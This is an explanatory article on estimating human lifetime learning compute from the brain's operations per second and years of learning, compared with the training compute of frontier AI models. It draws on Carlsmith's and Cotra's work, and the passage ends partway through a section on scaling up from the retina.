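# Human Lifetime Learning Compute and the Training Compute of Frontier AI Models

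## The calculation: brain operations per second times years of learning

Human lifetime learning compute is an estimate of how much computation goes into producing an adult mind. It is the number of operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does, multiplied by the number of seconds a person spends growing up. The result is usually between 10^23 and 10^25 arithmetic operations. People who study AI progress compare this number with the computation companies use to train AI models, and the largest training runs with published estimates now exceed it.

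The comparison grew out of attempts to forecast AI. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computer hardware would match the speed of the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, objected to forecasting from speed alone because hardware that can run an AI system is not enough. Someone also has to train the system, which means running it an enormous number of times. His colleague Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation that training would take. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her hypotheses, the Lifetime Anchor, bases the estimate on the computation in a human upbringing. She was sceptical of it and gave it 5% of the weight in her forecast, but people have since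 used its figure for that computation outside her forecast.

### Units, neurons and synapses

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a form of scientific notation. FLOP is the unit for a total amount of computation, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the unit for its rate. The two are easy to confuse because they look almost the same, but they differ as distance differs from speed. The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten and three are a factor of 1,000.

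A current AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and changes the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's performance. Training compute is the total FLOP in the run that produced the model, excluding earlier experiments. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

Carlsmith gives the standard picture of the brain. It has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron somewhat more or less likely to fire, and neuroscientists summarise the size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic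 weight. Synaptic weights are the closest thing in a brain to a model's parameters.

The brain estimate is the FLOP/s that a computer would need, with the right software, to perform tasks as well as a human brain. It does not assume that the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith concludes, mostly from counts of synapses and spikes, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and says that the science is "very far from settled". He also assumes that memory and communication between chips are never the bottleneck, so a real machine with the right FLOP/s could still fall short.

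### The multiplication

The formula has two terms:

human lifetime compute = brain estimate × seconds of learning

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. With a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s this gives

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

The usual range of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP comes from brain estimates of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would give 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

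The total does not depend on how fast the operations are performed. Carlsmith lists the V100, a common graphics chip of the time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. One V100 would need 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to perform 10^24 FLOP. A thousand of them at full speed would finish in about four months. A child's learning cannot be divided up this way, so it takes the full billion seconds.

In a 2022 explainer of Cotra's framework, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, identified two ambiguities in the phrase "compute to train the brain": how long the training lasted, and how much compute the brain used at each moment. If evolution counts as part of the training, Cotra's rough total rises to 10^41 FLOP. If only a single lifetime counts, the age at which training is taken to end makes much less difference.

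### Which years, and which hours

The 32-year figure reflects Cotra's choice of peak productivity as the endpoint, which suits a forecast about economic impact. The essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) calls the similar figure of 30 years "way overkill" because the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults and did not spend every minute of those 15 years learning efficiently. It also acknowledges that this point is probably worth less than one order of magnitude.

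The calculation confirms this. The table assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain throughout, and its last column counts 16 waking hours a day.

| Years counted | Seconds | FLOP, all hours | FLOP, waking hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.7 × 10^8 | 4.7 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 18 | 5.7 × 10^8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| 32 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

The lowest entry is about a third of the highest. Small children sleep more than eight hours a day, but even 15 years at 12 waking hours a day comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the central figure. Counting from conception adds nine months, about 2%, and Cotra dismisses the difference in a footnote.

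Which row is right depends on the comparison. Against a model that solves school mathematics, 15 or 18 years seems fair. Against a model that drafts legal opinions, the human needs law school and some practice, and 32 years is no longer overkill. Brain anatomy does not supply a natural stopping point much earlier than that: according to the review *Schizophrenia: a tale of two critical periods for prefrontal cortical development*, the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain, goes on shedding synapses through the third decade of life. (Adults keep learning after that too, of course, so the end of this process does not mark the end of learning.)

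Leaving out sleep is harder to defend than leaving out the later years. Neurons keep firing during sleep, and there is some evidence that sleep changes the connections between them. *Sleep deprivation increases levels of the synaptic density marker SV2A* reports an experiment in which 20 people went without sleep between two brain scans. Their levels of SV2A, a protein used as a proxy for the number of synapses, rose relative to those of a control group who slept. The study is small and the marker is indirect, but the result fits the idea that ordinary sleep trims synapses, which would make sleep part of learning. A model's total training compute also includes the less useful stretches of its training run, so subtracting sleep from the human total would bias the comparison.

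### A child's brain does not run at the adult rate

The formula applies the adult rate of operations to every second from birth. Brains vary enough with age that this assumption is worth checking.

Energy use is the best guide to how many operations the brain performs per second, because most of the brain's energy goes to signaling. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* puts the share at about 70%. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined two kinds of scan to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. It found that use peaks in childhood, when the brain takes glucose at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of its total daily energy requirement. *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity Risk?* (Kuzawa and Blair, 2019)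 places the peak at four to five years of age. It also reports that a gram of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) uses about 30% less glucose at birth than in an adult, and twice the adult amount by early childhood.

Synapse density and glucose use both rise above adult levels in childhood and then fall. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, collected published measurements of both. In the human frontal cortex, a newborn has a little over half the adult density of synapses and uses about half as much glucose. At three and a half years, synapse density is about 1.5 times the adult level and glucose use is about twice. By 15, density is within a fifth of the adult level, but glucose use is still about 1.5 times as high. Karbowski found that energy use per synapse stays roughly constant during development, with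 some departures in human adolescence. This supports using glucose as a rough proxy for the amount of signalling.

If computation is proportional to glucose use, the average rate over 32 years is about 1.35 times the adult rate. This figure comes from linear interpolation between Karbowski's frontal-cortex values, with the adult value used from age 20 onwards. Using synapse density instead of glucose gives about 1.2. The central estimate would then rise from 10^24 to perhaps 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If only the first 15 years are counted, the correction is larger, about 1.65, because the years of high glucose use make up more of the total. It raises the 15-year estimate from 4.7 × 10^23 to about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, offsetting a good part of the reduction from counting fewer years.

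These corrections are probably too high. Karbowski's figures are per unit of tissue, and a young child has less brain tissue than an adult. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* reports that the brain reaches adult volume at around age six. Oxygen use also rises much less than glucose use. The review *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* puts oxygen use at age six only 25% above the young adult rate, when glucose use is about double. Kuzawa and Blair mention one explanation, that children's brains divert some glucose into building synapses. The brain-lactate paper disputes this and finds no support for elevated use of glucose without oxygen in childhood. If oxygen is the better guide to signalling, the childhood peak nearly disappears from the calculation.

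The underlying data are thin. Kuzawa and Blair note that the one published series of glucose scans from birth to adulthood covers 29 children and seven adults, and that doctors had referred them for medical reasons, though the scans showed no obvious abnormality. The early synapse counts are worse. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* points out that Peter Huttenlocher's study, the starting point for much of this literature, had only one brain from the ages of 7 to 25 and one from 25 to 50.

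This weakness has little effect on the lifetime total. Even if a brain ran at twice the adult rate for all 32 years, which nobody claims, the total would only double. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's operations per second spans four orders of magnitude, so refining that estimate would improve the figure for human lifetime compute far more than refining the number of years.

### Acting and learning at once

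Training a machine learning model happens more or less once and takes far more compute than each use of the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

A brain does not separate training from running the way an AI model does. Carlsmith describes how a synapse's weight changes with the recent activity of the two neurons it joins, so the spikes that let a child read a sentence or catch a ball also alter the child's synapses. The 10^24 FLOP therefore covers everything the brain did in 32 years, including keeping balance, controlling digestion and idle thought. For an AI model, much of that would count as running the model, not training it. No one knows how to split the human total between learning and running, and the split may not be meaningful.

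Human lifetime compute is a generous estimate of the compute used for learning alone, because it counts all of the brain's processing, and some of that presumably does not contribute to learning. In a training run, the computer has to process each example before it can adjust the model, but all of that processing serves the training. If, for illustration, only a tenth of the brain's activity contributed to what a person learned, the figure to compare with a model's training compute would be 10^23 operations.

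### Two meanings of "gap"

The compute ratio is a model's training compute divided by human lifetime compute. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP in what Cotra calls the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for a ratio of 0.1. PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's figure, for a ratio of 2.5. Dividing PaLM's training compute by 10^9 seconds gives its break-even brain estimate, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at which PaLM and a person would have used equal compute. If the brain's true figure is higher, PaLM used less compute than a person.

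The ratio of training compute to human lifetime learning compute has risen because developers have paid for bigger training runs. This ratio is one thing people mean by the gap between machines and brains, and by this measure machines have passed brains and the gap is widening. The training compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, rests largely on public statements that are "often vague".

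The other meaning is the number of FLOP a machine needs to reach a fixed ability. That number falls as researchers find better methods. Epoch AI's 2022 explainer cites a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms since 2012, compared with a 10-billion-fold growth since 2010 in the compute that developers used. Both figures are old now, and the first may not carry over to language models. If an ability needed 10^24 FLOP under the old methods, equal to a human lifetime, a 44-fold improvement would reduce that to about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a fortieth of a lifetime.

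Training runs can grow while the compute needed for a given ability falls, so the gap between models and humans can grow by one measure and shrink by another in the same year. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the central human figure. A year later, its methods are ten times as efficient and it trains a new model with 10^26 FLOP. The new model used 100 times the human figure, but matching the old model's abilities would now take only 10^24 FLOP, equal to the human figure. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, is 100 times higher for the new run than for the old one, because the new run used ten times the FLOP with methods ten times as efficient.

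The ratio of training compute to human lifetime compute has risen mostly because budgets have grown, so the rise doesn't show that deep learning is getting worse at learning. Even if the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 44-fold, the next frontier model won't necessarily need less compute than a person, because developers have so far used far more compute on each generation of models than on the last.

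The fixed-ability meaning is the one that matters for efficiency, but it is harder to apply to people. For example, a machine that uses 10^19 FLOP to learn to label photographs appears 100,000 times as efficient as a human, whose lifetime total is 10^24 FLOP. But the human total also covers walking, talking and everything else a person can do, and there is no agreed way to work out what share of it went to recognising pictures.

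## Estimating the brain by counting synapses and spikes

Nearly all of the uncertainty in human lifetime compute comes from the brain estimate. The most common way to make this estimate is to multiply the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the FLOP a computer needs to reproduce the effect of a spike. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. His three other methods start from tasks that machines already perform, the brain's energy supply and its internal communication. Ralph Merkle, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark made mechanistic estimates in 1989, 1998 and 2017 respectively. Results of this kind run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, though the units do not always match. These writers reasoned in much the same way and differed mostly over the number of synapses and the firing rate. Their rough agreement is weak support for the method, since a mistake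 in the shared reasoning would affect all of the estimates.

A neuron is full of chemistry, and nobody could simulate all of it for a whole brain. Carlsmith cuts the problem down by looking only at signals between cells. If some process inside a neuron never changes what the neuron sends to other cells, it can't affect what the person does, and a model can omit it. If the process does change the outgoing signals, the model has to get those signals right, but it can get there by any route. That leaves four costs to add up:

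FLOP/s for the brain = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

A firing decision is the step from a neuron's inputs to a spike or no spike.

### How many spikes reach synapses each second

The neuron count is fairly secure, at 86 billion in an adult man, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are much harder to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope shows them, and they start to decay shortly after death. Textbooks give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or about 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. More specific estimates tend to fall near the bottom of that range. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, suggests 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar used 2.4 × 10^14.

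Estimates of the average firing rate have fallen over the years. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to miss the less active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

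The brain's limited energy supply gives a separate check on the firing rate, because every spike uses energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he set every parameter to minimize the energy used per spike, the answer rose to 0.94. At 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith gives this calculation the most weight and adopts 0.1 to 1 spike per second, while the experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10. If 10 is right, Lennie's estimate was too low by one or two orders of magnitude, and the top of the brain estimate rises by one order of magnitude.

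Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

### What one spike costs

A computer can reproduce the effect of one spike with a single addition, by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. Published estimates of the information in a synaptic weight range from under one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP. An operation in the brain estimate may therefore be simpler and less precise than one in a training run.

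Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike releases the chemical messenger only some of the time, with a probability that varies from below 0.1 to above 0.9 between synapses. Drawing a random number takes little compute, and most neural network models leave the randomness out, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might manipulate it in complicated ways. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for that time course alone. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP per spike to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for things he may have missed. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, synaptic transmission takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

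These estimates assume that a synapse needs no compute between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, hundreds or thousands of times the number of spikes they receive. Graphics chips also waste operations, because they are fastest at multiplying full grids of numbers, including zeros. One rough estimate for a brain-sized network on such chips is 10^17 FLOP/s, assuming 10^15 connections, most of them zeros, updated 100 times a second. Carlsmith regards the wasted operations as an engineering problem, and chip designers are working on it. Still, his assumption that idle synapses need no compute lowers the estimate by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the firing rate, before any other neuroscience is considered.

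### What it costs to decide whether to fire

The compute needed for firing decisions isn't negligible, even though the brain has a thousand or more synapses for every neuron. A model may have to recompute a neuron's state a thousand times a second, while each of its synapses receives a spike once a second or less. How much compute firing decisions need depends on which neuron model is good enough. The table shows the options Carlsmith considers.

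| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind AI models use, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model: equations for the channels that let ions through the membrane | 1.2 × 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one detailed cortical neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
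| The detailed neuron simulation itself (very rough) | 10^13 | 10^24 |

Carlsmith takes the first three rows as his range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley figure is already higher than needed. The FLOP counts for the second and third rows come from a 2004 paper in which Eugene Izhikevich compared his own model with others, and Carlsmith did not verify them. A model would also need fewer FLOPs if it didn't have to check at every step whether the neuron fires. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, suggested adding up the inputs over a longer stretch and then working out all the spikes in that stretch together.

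The evidence that simple neuron models suffice is mixed. In one test, experimenters injected a random electric current into neurons in a dish. A model that adds up its input and fires when the total reaches a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes from pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) and 81.6% from another type. The current went straight into the cell body, so the test left out any processing in the neuron's branches. Nobody knows what percentage would be enough, either. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation, where statistics on volume, pauses and turn-taking would get many features right without producing one meaningful sentence.

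The ideal test of how much compute a neuron needs would be a simulated animal that behaves like the real one. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. A shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to have been the main obstacle, so this failure tells us little about how much compute a neuron needs. It does suggest that neuroscientists were far from being able to run the test.

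### Learning and everything else

Learning is the part of the brain's compute that matters most for estimating human lifetime compute, and it is among the least certain. Carlsmith's range for learning is from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. One reason for a low figure is that many of the physical changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many synapses sit) appear or disappear over two weeks. Even if each such change took a lot of compute, the total would be negligible compared with the compute needed for 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

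Known learning rules also suggest small numbers. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, which is used to train current AI models, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network, because the learning step is a second pass through it in reverse. Three of the experts favoured estimates in that region for the brain. Lennie's energy budget is consistent with this, since more than half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning. Energy is only a loose guide to FLOP, though, because a process that uses very little energy can take many FLOP to simulate.

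Konrad Kording, another of the experts, argued that the brain might be adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more channels than synapses. The allowance for learning also grows quickly if the slow chemistry inside a neuron has to be tracked separately. If the patch of cell around each synapse contains ten interacting chemical variables that change in ways that matter 100 times a second, tracking them takes about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses. Such chemistry is usually ignored because it is too slow to affect what a person is thinking at the moment. That is a good reason to leave it out of an estimate for running a brain, but not out of one for learning, which can happen slowly.

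Carlsmith thinks the remaining kinds of signalling add little. Neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift between cells, can take several hundred spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to affect behaviour in some animals, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith notes that the long-accepted ratio of ten glia to one neuron was wrong, as a warning about how shaky even basic facts about the brain can be. He is less sure about the direct electrical connections between some neurons, which may need an update at every time step, but relies on the fact that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

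### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

Carlsmith estimates that synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning each take about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he uses the same range for the total. Adding the three would triple it, but he considers that precision misleading for such rough numbers. He also acknowledges that the ranges are not independent. He started with one FLOP per spike and noticed that allowing 10 to 100 times more would cover most of the complications he knew of.

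In the estimate for synaptic transmission, the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another factor of 10, and the compute per spike by a factor of 100. The compute per spike adds as much uncertainty as the other two combined, and it is the only one of the three that nobody has measured. Microscopes can improve the synapse count, and better recordings or energy budgets can improve the firing rate, but even if both were known exactly, the estimate would still span a factor of 100. The unmeasured part is larger for firing decisions, where the neuron count is nearly fixed and the whole factor of 10,000 comes from the choice of model.

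On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the three factors are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike. They multiply to about 10^15 FLOP/s, the central figure of the previous section. The product reaches either end of its range only if all three factors are at the same extreme. That would be unlikely if their errors were unrelated, but a scientist who thinks synapses are complicated will probably think the same of the rest of the neuron.

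Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. His impression is that most computational neuroscientists with a view would find Hodgkin-Huxley models more detailed than necessary. Many have no view, and several told him that a scientist's opinion often comes from the tradition they trained in.

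### The case for a lower figure

Some AI researchers who have rechecked these inputs would cut the estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, which removes the top order of magnitude. They think 10^15 synapses is too many, because the figure of several thousand synapses per neuron comes from pyramidal cells, and most of the brain's neurons are of other types. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells with few synapses each. They also think one spike per second is too high, since the evidence on silent neurons and energy use suggests a rate closer to 0.1.

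The first correction looks right. The second depends heavily on Lennie's calculation, which covers only the cortex. Multiplying Sarpeshkar's 2.4 × 10^14 synapses by Lennie's preferred firing rate gives about 4 × 10^13 spikes through synapses per second, well inside the lower range. Lennie's generous rate gives 2.3 × 10^14, a little above that range.

The same researchers also see no need for 100 FLOP per spike. On one account of cortical neurons, a cluster of synapses on a branch triggers a local pulse only when enough of them are active together, and any such cluster can help the neuron fire. A computer could imitate this with a few logical operations, an AND within each cluster and an OR between clusters, using well under one FLOP per spike. An engineer who understood what the brain's circuits compute could also write that computation directly for a chip instead of copying each neuron.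 The researchers guess that this might cut the compute by another factor of 100, but they don't derive that number. They conclude that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the compute a machine would need to run at human level.

The 10^14 figure is 10^14 spikes at one FLOP each, so it does not depend on the guess. The factor of 100 is a margin for error below that figure. That margin has to cover all the compute needed for learning, along with anything else that one FLOP per spike leaves out, and the calculation above with ten chemical variables would exceed it by a factor of ten. People who agree on the number of synapses can still disagree about whether the estimate should be 10^14 or 10^17.

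### Neurons with computing branches

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, whereas a simple model treats them only as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, these local spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes from the cell body. If each branch processes its inputs before passing them on, one neuron performs the computation of a small network.

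In 2020, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to find out how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single neuron. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed simulation of one kind of pyramidal cell from the cortex, and trained deep networks to predict its behaviour millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers and 128 channels per layer (a channel is roughly one artificial neuron applied repeatedly over time) predicted spikes almost perfectly by a standard measure and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. These receptors respond to voltage as well as to a chemical messenger, and their effects last a long time, which lets inputs interact in complicated ways.

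Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run the large network. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 milliseconds into 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps. The other six layers take about 3.4 million in total. The whole network therefore takes roughly 10 million steps per millisecond of simulated time. Each step is two FLOP, so one neuron requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate. At that rate, a billion seconds of life would take 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

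Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives too high a total, for the same reason that 10^15 synapses is too high. A granule cell in the cerebellum has few inputs and should be far easier to imitate than a large pyramidal cell. Applying the full per-neuron estimate only to the 17 billion or so neurons outside the cerebellum lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20. At one spike per second, only one or two of the 1,278 synapses are active in a given millisecond, so a program that skipped the zeros in the input could avoid almost all of the first layer's computation, but the other six layers would still need more than a third of the original total. Neither correction brings the estimate close to 10^17.

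The more serious doubts are about whether a network that size is needed. Beniaguev, Segev and London call their figure an upper bound and think a smaller network could probably do the same. Their network predicted exact spike times and voltages, and a brain may not depend on either so precisely. It also imitated a simulated neuron rather than a real one. Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful machine to predict something doesn't make the thing a powerful computer. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but no one can run software on a hurricane. To settle part of this, the three researchers proposed trying to teach a real cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which a seven-layer network can do. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn the task.

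Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites adds the inputs and applies one nonlinear step, which takes about 1,010 FLOP if the nonlinear step takes 10. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises the total to only 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of such steps can't exceed the number of inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold.

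The argument that dendrites add little compute holds for a model that processes every input at every time step, but the low brain estimates count operations only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second each, 1,000 inputs deliver about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the model must also recompute 100 branches every millisecond, the branches take hundreds of times as much compute as the spikes. Whether dendrites add little compute therefore depends on whether a program can skip idle branches, and no one has shown that it always can.

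In 2015, Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, used a different method to estimate 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though the method does not justify four significant figures. His estimate allows for computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. Its agreement with the 2 × 10^21 above is weak evidence for either figure, because both estimates assume that dendrites do a lot of computation and will be too high if dendrites turn out to be simple.

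### Levels of detail, and simulating against performing

Estimates are much higher still when the aim is to copy the brain itself. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain closely enough that the simulation behaves as that brain would. They did not know how much detail this would take, so they estimated the compute needed at a range of levels of detail.

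| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Metabolome: the small molecules in each part of a cell | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Carlsmith thinks the figures were very rough, and the inputs for the second row seem to multiply to 10^19. That row is far above his own central estimate mainly because the simulation updates every synapse at every time step. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees placed the necessary level between the second and third rows, which differ by seven orders of magnitude. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Henry Markram, who has led efforts to simulate brains in detail, estimates about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 for one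 that follows the molecules in real time.

None of these estimates has to equal the compute needed to do what a brain does. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few processor steps. It can also get the same product by simulating a pocket calculator, tracking the voltage in thousands of transistors and reading the answer off the simulated display, but this takes vastly more computation. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors switching a billion times a second, so someone who counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It can perform about 10^14. If Carlsmith didn't understand the chip and applied the method he uses for the brain, he would overestimate its FLOP/s by a factor of 200,000.

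Emulating an old game console takes more computing power the more faithful the copy has to be. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its hardware perfectly found that a 3-gigahertz computer could barely keep up, while less exact emulators had run well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Those emulators needed patches for particular games and sometimes got a detail wrong, but people played the same games on them.

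At least one neuron seems to use complicated biology to do a simple computation. It helps a locust jump away from something about to hit it, and the elaborate electrical behaviour of its dendrites seems to carry out a few ordinary operations, including a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do these directly. It may also be possible to save compute on groups of neurons. The activity of a local network of thousands of cells often varies along only about ten dimensions, perhaps because neurons are unreliable and the brain needs many of them to hold one value steady, a problem digital chips don't have. Carlsmith says that, with more time, he would have investigated this possibility first.

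A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives is a less tidy example. It produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and simple models reproduce those rhythms well. But Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit for much of her career, told Carlsmith that its biological details also let it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do. A modeller who left out those details as unnecessary would therefore lose an ability the animal uses.

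The chip comparison is a good reason to expect that 10^21 FLOP/s is far more than necessary, but a poor guide to how much more. Engineers know that a V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s because they designed it, and there is no corresponding specification for a cortex. The comparison is also more informative about the compute needed to run a trained brain than about the compute needed to train one. Once somebody knows what the locust's neuron computes, a few lines of code can replace it. But human lifetime compute covers the years in which a brain is still acquiring its skills, so a substitute that uses less compute would need a learning method that learns as much as a child does from the same experience.

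## Estimating the brain from tasks, energy and communication

Counting synapses gives a good estimate of the brain's compute only if spikes through synapses are the right thing to count. Carlsmith's other three methods avoid that assumption to varying degrees. They are the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose task a machine can already do; the limit method, which is based on energy; and the communication method.

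Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares estimating the brain's compute to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists to learn from. If that bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is enough, though a better builder might need fewer. If it is steel, the planner has to work out how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel. Brains are like the steel bridge because they don't run on FLOP. All of Carlsmith's methods therefore look for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, and none of them finds the minimum.

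### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. It has about a million output cells, called ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec, a robotics researcher, assumed that each ganglion cell reports whether there is an edge or a movement in its patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so he calculated:

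10^6 cells × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, multiplied his estimate for the retina by that number to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This scaling step is shaky. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier version in which he scaled up the same retina estimate by the number of neurons and got 10^13.

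The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to different light levels and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Neural networks that predict the output of ganglion cells capture more of this, and they need far more compute. Maheswaranathan et al. (2019) trained one on salamander cells responding to natural scenes, and Carlsmith estimates that a similar network for a whole human retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s. Batty et al. (2017) trained another on primate cells, and he estimates that a network like theirs would take 10^14 FLOP/s at that scale. The table shows the whole-brain estimates he gets by scaling up the retina estimates in different ways.

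| Scaled up by | Factor | From Moravec's 10^9 per second | From the two networks, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Number of neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
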